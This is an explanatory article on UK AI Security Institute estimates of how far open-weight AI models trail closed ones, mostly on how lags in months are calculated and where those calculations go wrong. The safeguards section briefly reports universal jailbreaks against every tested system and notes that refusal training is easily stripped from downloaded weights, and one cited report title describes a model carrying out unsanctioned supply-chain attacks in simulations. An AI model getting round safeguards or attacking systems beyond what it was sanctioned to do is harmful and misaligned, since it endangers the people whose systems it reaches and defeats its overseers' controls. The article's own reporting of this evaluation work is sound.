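# UK AI Security Institute estimates of how far open-weight AI models trail closed ones

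## The institute, the models and the published figures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Since late 2025 it has also published estimates of how many months the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. The first estimate, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, was four to eight months on general benchmarks. The second, in a shorter July 2026 post titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was four to seven months on tests of hacking skill. In the same post, AISI disclosed that its earlier cyber tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

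### What AISI is and what it gets to test

The UK government founded the institute out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023, around the time it hosted the first major AI Safety Summit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the government, describes the institute's job as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its scope included open-source systems from the beginning. Ministers said it would not regulate, designate any system as safe, or be responsible for release decisions.

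The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary, according to *Our First Year*, a review that Ilott and Leung wrote as its director and chief technology officer. The total had passed 30 by December 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, though until then most of the results had gone only to government and AI companies. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, issued on 18 December 2025, lists policy decisions and talks with developers among the government's uses of the findings.

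AISI tests closed models both before and after their release, and has worked with developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Usually, a developer gives it access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). AISI says this access sometimes comes before public release, and sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested an OpenAI model before its release with the filters against hacking disabled. It also disabled the cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Such access helps in estimating how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because a filter that stopped a closed model halfway through a hacking task would lower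 its score and make the open-weight models look closer to it than they are.

AISI often cannot use the interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model, and it warns that it may underestimate what models can do at their best.

AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and only legislation would change that. They recount how fragile this voluntary access proved in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK. On the institute's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to put it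 on a statutory footing. MPs were still asking for this two years later, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, which it can download like anybody else once the weights are released. In July 2026 it intended to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but had to wait because the model's developer had scheduled the release of the weights for the end of that month. For the closed models in a lag estimate, AISI depends on the goodwill of a few companies and, since September, visibly on that of the US government too. Without that goodwill it could still test closed models, but only after they went on sale, and probably with the safeguards running.

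### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The two main open-weight models in the July estimate, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can only send the model requests through a website, an app or an API. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed.

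"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", and the December publication uses the two confusingly. In section 7, AISI calls a model open-source when the developer makes its parameters, code and training process freely available, and open-weight when only the parameters are available. (The glossary has "training data" where section 7 has "training process".) It then reports a gap of four to eight months between closed and "open-source" models. But very few strong models meet the strict definition. The downloadable models closest to the frontier in 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama series, were released as weights without their training data. So the models in the December comparison are mostly open-weight. A reader who applied section 7 literally would think the gap described fully open projects, a much smaller and generally weaker group.

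By July AISI had switched to "open weight", which is the accurate term for both estimates. The distinction matters to researchers who want to rebuild a model or find out what data it was trained on, but much less for misuse, because running a model privately and changing its behaviour requires only the weights.

The same property explains much of these models' appeal. A hospital or a bank can host one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI lists such benefits alongside the risks, and its Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights.

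### Safeguards

Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and they can monitor use and ban customers who break the rules.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that changes the model's weights. The others are part of the service that the developer builds around the model, so they do not apply when someone runs a downloaded copy on private hardware. AISI says that someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people already hold.

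Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to comply across a range of forbidden requests, for every system it has tested, though the effort required has changed. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another, with the two released six months apart. Safeguards on closed models therefore make misuse slower and harder, by an amount that varies widely between developers and subjects.

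A government measures the lag to estimate roughly how long defenders have before a capability seen in a closed model appears in an open-weight model that anyone can run without the same safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders have to prepare before the open-weight model is released.

### The frontier and the time horizon

The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date on a given set of tests. It rises when a new model beats the record and stays flat in between. In AISI's tests, for example, the frontier on cyber tasks that require one to three years of professional experience rose from below 9% success in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

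A frontier is defined by a set of tests, and a model can lead on one set while trailing on another. In its July post, AISI describes Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong general model from Anthropic, as below the cyber frontier. People also use "frontier models" loosely to mean the most advanced models. That sense is too loose for measuring a lag, because the lag depends on which closed model counts as the leader and on which tests.

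Percentage scores stop tracking progress once models solve nearly everything in a test. The time horizon avoids this problem, at least for a while. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American non-profit, developed the method. An evaluator collects tasks of very different lengths, records or estimates how long an expert takes on each, and has the model attempt them repeatedly. Success generally falls as tasks get longer. The evaluator fits a curve to that decline and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

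A time horizon of one hour therefore doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes. The model succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length, so anyone who needed it to succeed nearly every time would have to give it much shorter tasks.

On AISI's cyber tasks, the time horizon of the best models grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the doubling time was at most roughly eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 the institute had an internal estimate of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and two later closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

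These rates affect how large a gap in ability a given lag represents. If the length of tasks that frontier models can manage doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can manage tasks half as long as the leading model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model eight months behind can manage tasks less than a third as long. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

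### The published figures

AISI has published three ranges for the gap between open-weight and closed models. The first uses outside data from METR and from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks and combines their scores into an index.

| Made public | Domain | Data source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | General capability | External data (Artificial Analysis and METR) | 4 to 8 months |
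| July 2026 | Cyber | AISI's own tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026, from earlier internal work | Cyber, for open-weight models released January to September 2025 | AISI's own tests | 6 to 10 months |

The estimates in the first two rows cover different subjects and use different methods, so the second is not an update of the first, and the drop in the upper end from eight months to seven does not show that the lag shrank. The December range combines the results of two outside benchmarks, four months on the Artificial Analysis index and eight on METR's time horizons, and measures how long closed models stayed ahead before an open-weight model caught up. For the July range, AISI ran its own hacking tests on two new open-weight models and looked back to see which earlier closed models they resembled.

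The case that the gap is narrowing rests on the second and third rows, which at least share a subject and an evaluator. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that relayed the results on 20 July, made this comparison and reported that the gap had shrunk this year. The comparison is the right one to make, but for the 2025 tests AISI gives only the range and the period in which the models came out, without naming the models or publishing their scores. Outsiders can examine how GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed in 2026, but they cannot check the 2025 estimate of six to ten months.

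People sometimes cite a fourth figure, which comes from a remark by Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, that open-source models may be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Figueiredo (2026) reported the remark in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* on 4 June 2026, some weeks before the cyber post. The figure is consistent with what AISI published in July, but it was a spoken estimate and is better treated as an early indication of AISI's thinking than as another measurement.

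## How a lag in months is calculated

To calculate a lag, an evaluator takes an open-weight model and a closed model that perform about equally well and counts the months between their release dates. The result depends on which models the evaluator pairs, which date it uses for each, and how close two scores have to be to count as equal. Any of these choices can change the result by a month or more.

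### Matching lag, look-back lag and current lag

For the December 2025 estimate, AISI started with closed models. It took a closed model that had led the field, noted its score, and looked for the first open-weight model to equal or beat that score. The time between the two releases is the matching lag:

*matching lag = release date of the first open-weight model to reach the closed model's score − release date of the closed model*

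In July 2026 AISI worked from the other end. It took a new open-weight model and looked for the earlier frontier model that it performed like, which gives the look-back lag:

*look-back lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the frontier closed model it performs like*

Both numbers stay fixed once the two models are out. Someone who wants to know how far behind open-weight models are today needs the current lag, which changes daily:

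*current lag on day t = t − release date of the frontier closed model that the best open-weight model on day t performs like*

AISI's July comparisons illustrate the calculation. On its narrow cyber tasks, which test single hacking skills, AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research group, lists release dates of 24 November 2025 for Opus 4.5 and 24 April 2026 for V4-Pro, so V4-Pro's look-back lag is five months. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), so its look-back lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

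If no other open-weight model reached those levels sooner, the matching lags of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are also five months and 4.3 months. The two methods give different results when a single open-weight release overtakes several closed models. If DeepSeek had never released V4-Pro and no other open-weight model had matched Opus 4.5 first, GLM-5.2 would have matched both Anthropic models on 16 June, after 6.7 months and 4.3 months. The average matching lag would be 5.5 months, while GLM-5.2's look-back lag would still be 4.3 months. So when strong open-weight releases are rare, an average of matching lags will tend to be higher than a look-back lag, even with the same models and scores.

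An open-weight model also rarely matches a closed model's score exactly, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count from the best closed model it beat or the first one it failed to beat. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a chart of gaps on the Artificial Analysis index, counts from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight one. This method gives the shorter lag. For example, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 (released 20 April 2026) scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) at 153.5. Kimi K2.6's lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

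### How the lag moves between releases

The current lag grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops. The table shows the lag through spring and summer 2026, assuming V4-Pro and then GLM-5.2 were the best open-weight models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Closed model it performs like | Current lag |
|---|---|---|---|
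| 24 April (V4-Pro comes out) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5.0 months |
| 15 June | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| 16 June (GLM-5.2's weights come out) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| 26 July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 5.6 months |

AISI's July figures for these tasks are in the first and third rows, where the lag is lowest. Over the 53 days that V4-Pro led, the current lag averaged 5.8 months. In general, the average lag while a model leads is the lag on its release day plus half the time until the next leading release.

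The release-day figure is the right one for defenders who want to know how much warning they had before a capability became downloadable, because that warning ends when the weights are released. It understates how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones.

Epoch AI avoids the low point by calculating the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaging the results, which gave four months on general benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and counts back to the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Using the last such date lowers the figure again, because a closed model may have held the record for months before a stronger one replaced it, and Epoch AI counts only from the replacement.

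### Closed models that no open-weight model has matched

A matching lag can be measured only once an open-weight model has matched the closed one. Until then, the lag is known only to be longer than the time since the closed model's release. AISI faced this problem in December because several leading closed models still had no open-weight equal on the Artificial Analysis index as of the third quarter of 2025. It marked these models with dotted lines on its chart but did not explain how it treated them in the four-month estimate.

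Leaving out closed models that open-weight models haven't yet matched makes the average lag too low, because the models that take longest to match are more likely to be excluded. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and call it right-censoring. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients, with about 31% of cases unfinished on average. Dropping the unfinished cases lowered the median time from its true value of 25 to 22.1, and lowered the upper quartile by more, from 35.4 to 30.4.

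The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which works through the durations from shortest to longest. At each duration where an event occurs, it calculates the share of cases still under observation that got past that point without an event. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion surviving. An unfinished case counts as under observation up to its present age and then leaves the calculation. In the simulation by Alligon and colleagues, this method gave a median of 25.1.

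Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. By 23 July, no open-weight model had matched either one's cyber capabilities, so the matching lag was more than 3.5 months for Mythos Preview and more than 3.0 months for GPT-5.5. The most cyber-capable open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was only at the level of Opus 4.6. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3, the one obvious challenger. A joint assessment that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published with AISI that day (CAISI, 2026) also put Kimi K3 significantly below the leading closed models on cyber tests.

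Averaging only the two completed pairs from AISI's narrow tasks gives a lag of 4.6 months. Including the ages of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as if they were finished lags makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 3.9 months. If both models eventually took nine months to match (a number chosen only for illustration), the average across all four pairs would be 6.8 months.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator would not have helped in July. Both newer models were younger than 4.3 months, the shorter of the two completed lags, so they would have left the calculation before the first match and had no effect on the result. Mythos Preview would have to remain unmatched until 16 August to outlast the lag of Opus 4.6, and until 7 November to pass the top of AISI's four-to-seven-month range. Using the estimator also means assuming that unmatched models resemble matched ones of the same age. That is doubtful here,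 since AISI counted these two models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

A look-back lag can nearly always be calculated, because a new open-weight model can be paired with some older closed one, but it doesn't account for the closed models that are still ahead. yaroslavvb attaches this warning to the chart, in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

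### Which release date to use

A closed model can have several dates, because the developer may announce it, give it to a few partners, and open it to the public months later. Epoch AI's table gives two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024 for its first publication and 16 April 2025 for the version that customers could use. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores slightly above o3 on the same index, came out on 27 January 2026. Its lag behind o3 is 13.2 months counted from the earlier date and 9.4 months from the later one. The choice of date changes the result by nearly four months, which is as long as some of the lags that people are trying to measure.

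Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April only to a limited group of defensive partners (Airbus Protect, 2026), so a count that began with public access would not have started then. April is the better start for measuring preparation time, because the partners could begin to find and fix weaknesses and everyone else had learned what such a model could do. Even a count from April may begin late, because Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

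A model may also improve after its release date. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second simulation that the first had failed. An open-weight model could match the first checkpoint but fall well short of the second, even though both have the same announcement date, 7 April. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested later checkpoints but plotted them on its charts at the original release date. A lag calculated from those points could be too long, because the closed model may have gained some of its abilities after that date.

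The lag for an open-weight model can be counted from the day people can use the model or the day they can download its weights. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, with a countdown on the model's download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company kept the date. For those 11 days Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model, since nobody outside the company could copy it or strip out its safeguards, so the weights date is the right one for a study of misuse. The choice changes Kimi K3's lag by about a third of a month. It hardly matters for GLM-5.2, which reached paying subscribers on 13 June, three days before its weights came out.

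Rounding also makes the lag slightly less precise. AISI dates models by month and reports lags in whole months. February to June counts as four months, but the real interval could be from just over three months to nearly five. In this case it was 4.3 months. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5, which AISI paired on its longer simulated attacks, the interval was 6.7 months, which appears as 7 in the published range.

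### What "comparable" means with 70 tasks

AISI's narrow-task comparison uses 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI calls two models comparable when their average success rates are close, but gives no numerical threshold. Two models that look comparable could still differ in their true success rates, by an amount that depends on the statistical error in those averages.

AISI set out its formula for this error in the December publication. It first works out a success rate for every task, such as 0.3 for three successes in ten attempts. It then takes the standard deviation of those rates, *s*, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks, *n*:

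*standard error of the mean = s / √n*

A hypothetical model might solve 60% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks. A spread that wide is plausible because models tend to solve a given task nearly every time or hardly ever. The standard error would be 0.40 / √70, or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the average, so the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 51% to 69%.

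Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. AISI gave all its models the same tasks, and hard tasks are mostly hard for every model. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the formula for this paired case, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and treats the differences as a single sample. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, their standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval is about 6 points either way. In this example, an open-weight model could score nearly 6 points lower than a closed one and still be statistically indistinguishable from it. If the two models had instead attempted separate sets of tasks, and each score had a standard error of 4.8 points, the interval would be 13 points either way.

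A gap in points is converted to months by dividing it by the rate at which frontier scores were rising. On apprentice-level tasks, the climb to 50% that AISI reported in December 2025 works out at about 2 points a month. On expert-level tasks, the rate was about 6 points a month. No model had completed one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's tests, though with a larger working budget than in the 70-task comparison. An error of 6 points would therefore change the lag by about three months at the slower rate and one month at the faster. The rate for a mix of easy and hard tasks probably falls between the two, so the lag of four or five months that AISI reports would be uncertain by one to three months either way.

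These error bars are probably too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small test sets and found that intervals built from the standard error missed the true value more often than they should. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. If a model gets everything right, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty from a handful of tasks. The exact percentages do not carry over to AISI's estimates, because the simulated questions had one right-or-wrong answer each while AISI averages over several attempts, but AISI also has few tasks. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, whereas a model that is good at one reverse-engineering task is likely to be good at the next.

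AISI ran two checks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the February closed models at all four levels of difficulty, and AISI arrived at the same pairs when it used its full suite of 96 tasks and let models process 20 times as much text per task. The second check makes it unlikely that the text budget produced the result. It is weaker evidence about the choice of tasks, since 70 of the 96 were the same. Agreement at the expert level adds little because that level has only eight tasks, and a standard deviation of 0.40 across them gives a standard error of 14 percentage points.

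If two models count as equal whenever a test can't tell them apart, a noisier test will also make the lag look shorter, because an open-weight model will seem to have caught more closed models. Epoch AI, for example, resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This gives a lag of four months. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the same data would give six months.

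### From months to capability

The gap in ability behind a given lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind can manage tasks shorter by a factor of

*2^(L/D)*

For cyber tasks, *D* can be either AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months or its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. AISI says the February figure is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, though the November estimate was eight months under both standards. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving out each in turn gave February estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. There is less data on long tasks, with only six of eight hours or more.

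The next table applies both doubling times to both of AISI's cyber lags. The factors in it are illustrative, because AISI has not published them and the calculation assumes steady exponential progress.

| Lag | Task length doubles every 8 months | Task length doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months (through most of 2025) | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 2.4 to 4.4 times |
| 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

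Pairing each lag with the doubling time that AISI estimated at about the same date implies that closed models could manage tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could in 2025, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in 2026. The gap in ability, if anything, grew, even though the lag fell by about a third.

However, this pairing is open to challenge because the 4.7-month trend begins in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared, and so covers 2025 as well. If it held throughout that year, the 2025 gap was 2.4 to 4.4 times and has since narrowed. The right figure for 2025 probably lies between this range and the one based on the slower pace, because a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025 reaches back partly into the slower period. Other estimates of the recent pace would also change the answer. According to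 The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which would put the July 2026 gap at 1.6 to 2.3 times. This evidence doesn't show whether the gap in ability widened or narrowed, only that the faster pace could offset most of the improvement in months.

The formula also fails when a closed model is far ahead of the trend. In a separate analysis of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Mythos Preview was about nine months of ordinary progress ahead of it. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, so it was also about nine months behind Mythos Preview when its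 weights came out, although its look-back lag was 4.3 months.

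## The December 2025 estimate from general benchmarks

Section 7 of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months. The two ends of the range are separate results that AISI calculated from outside data on two kinds of test, not a margin of error around a single estimate. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why the tests disagree.

### Four months on the Artificial Analysis index

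The four-month figure comes from version 2.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks covering maths, coding, multilingual ability and reasoning. Most problems in such benchmarks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

AISI's chart shows how long open-weight models took to match each of five closed models: 4.3, 5.7, 7.5, 13.7 and 18.2 months. The average is 9.9 months and the median 7.5, so the headline figure of "around 4 months" can't be a summary of all five. It is closest to the shortest lag, 4.3 months. AISI doesn't explain why it chose that figure, but it presumably wanted a recent value rather than one raised by the slow early matches.

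AISI did not name the models, but one pair appears to be OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released 4.3 months later on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the same interval, 130 days, for R1 on a different Artificial Analysis index. The match in dates could be a coincidence, but if this is the pair on AISI's chart, the four-month figure describes January 2025, eleven months before AISI published it.

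### Eight months on METR's time horizons

The eight-month figure comes from models' time horizons on three sets of METR tasks: HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. The tasks cover machine learning engineering, cybersecurity, software and reasoning, and the longer ones require a model to use tools over many steps.

This chart has nine completed lags, ranging from 0.9 to 21.5 months, with an average of 8.1 and a median of 6.2. One is exactly 8.0 months, so the headline figure could be either the average or the lag for a single pair.

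AISI calls eight months an upper bound but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that METR tests only some models. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may skip certain releases. The recorded lag is too long if METR skipped an open-weight model that would have matched a closed one earlier, but too short if it skipped a closed model that was the first to reach a given level. The upper bound also covers only completed lags, so it doesn't limit how long the closed models that are still unmatched will stay ahead.

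METR's own reading of its data is close to AISI's. In a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. According to a reader's comment under the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, METR later put the time horizon of the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Epoch AI's dates, the two models were released 8.4 months apart.

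A time horizon also depends on counting single attempts. The forum user louismegatron argued that Chinese models could equal the leading American ones on METR's tasks by trying twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 51% in two attempts. The formula treats attempts as independent, which flatters the weaker model, because a model that fails a task once usually fails it again for the same reason. It also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. In hacking that is often easy, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so a lag based on single attempts may overstate the practical difference there.

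### Why the two figures differ

AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may optimise more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would raise their models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index without a matching gain in ability. It also suggests that open-weight models may have more trouble than closed ones with long tasks, which only METR's tests would detect.

The Artificial Analysis tests are well known and mostly short, while METR's are largely private and often long, so benchmark optimisation and difficulty with long tasks would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to vary one property and hold the other constant. If benchmark optimisation is the cause, open-weight models should do worse on private tests even when the tasks are short, whereas if long tasks are the cause, they should do worse on those even when the test is public.

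*How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, is the most direct attempt since then. The team took 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private, and set score thresholds on each, usually 5 percentage points apart. For every threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight one. About 110 usable results gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. AISI's two figures fit this split well, since the one from the Artificial Analysis index is in line with the public benchmarks and the one from METR is in line with the private ones.

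The private set includes METR's long tasks but also much shorter reasoning tests, and the reasoning category had the largest lag, which favours the first hypothesis. The team cautions that the data have weaknesses. Many of the public scores come from the developers themselves. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could exaggerate closed models' lead. Evaluators with private questions also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from leaking, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

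CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers, and it reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check the set-up. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
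|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school maths) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software porting) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The two software tests make the best comparison because the work is similar. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Points near the top of a scale are harder to gain, so comparing odds (the share passed divided by the share failed) is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both, which doesn't fit the first hypothesis. Porting a whole tool may also take longer than fixing one fault,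 so the comparison doesn't fully control for task length.

The table suggests another explanation, which AISI doesn't mention. Every model scores close to 100% on the maths test, so open-weight models would appear to have caught up even if they hadn't. Well-known benchmarks tend to be older and therefore easier for current models. Some of the advantage that open-weight models have on public tests may come from this ceiling rather than from special preparation.

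Evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker. GLM-5.2 came close to the closed leaders on long coding tasks but clearly trailed them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. That is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of extended command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Both comparisons rely heavily on developers' own scores on public tests, which the first hypothesis calls into question. Open-weight models do fall well behind on some long public tasks. On ExploitBench, a public test in which a model builds a working exploit over many steps, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 against 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

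Optimisation for familiar benchmarks is the better supported of the two explanations, and long tasks may also contribute. The eight-month figure is therefore the better guide to how the models would perform on unfamiliar work. The WeirdML team suspect that even private benchmarks understate the gap on real work, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from, but they call this speculation.

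### Other estimates of the general gap

Epoch AI measures the same gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported a lag of about three months. The unrounded figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months, without an interval, and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

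Epoch AI described the newer gap as slightly larger. This is weak evidence of a change, because the newer estimate of four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and the two were calculated differently. The October figure averages the lag over levels of ability that models reached between January 2023 and October 2025, while the May figure averages the daily lag over five months of 2026.

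The eight-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart and OpenAI released them 8.5 months apart. Much of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

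In November 2026, the May figure was still the latest general estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of work on the subject. In a narrower result from September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used 60 photos of furniture assembly. Developers are unlikely to have prepared for that test in particular, and the lag is close to the range estimated from private benchmarks.

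The lag implied by CAISI's overall rating of GLM-5.2 also falls between AISI's two figures. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December 2025, so the look-back lag is 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Both figures use the same open-weight model and release date, so the difference of nearly three months comes from the tests and the rule for pairing models.

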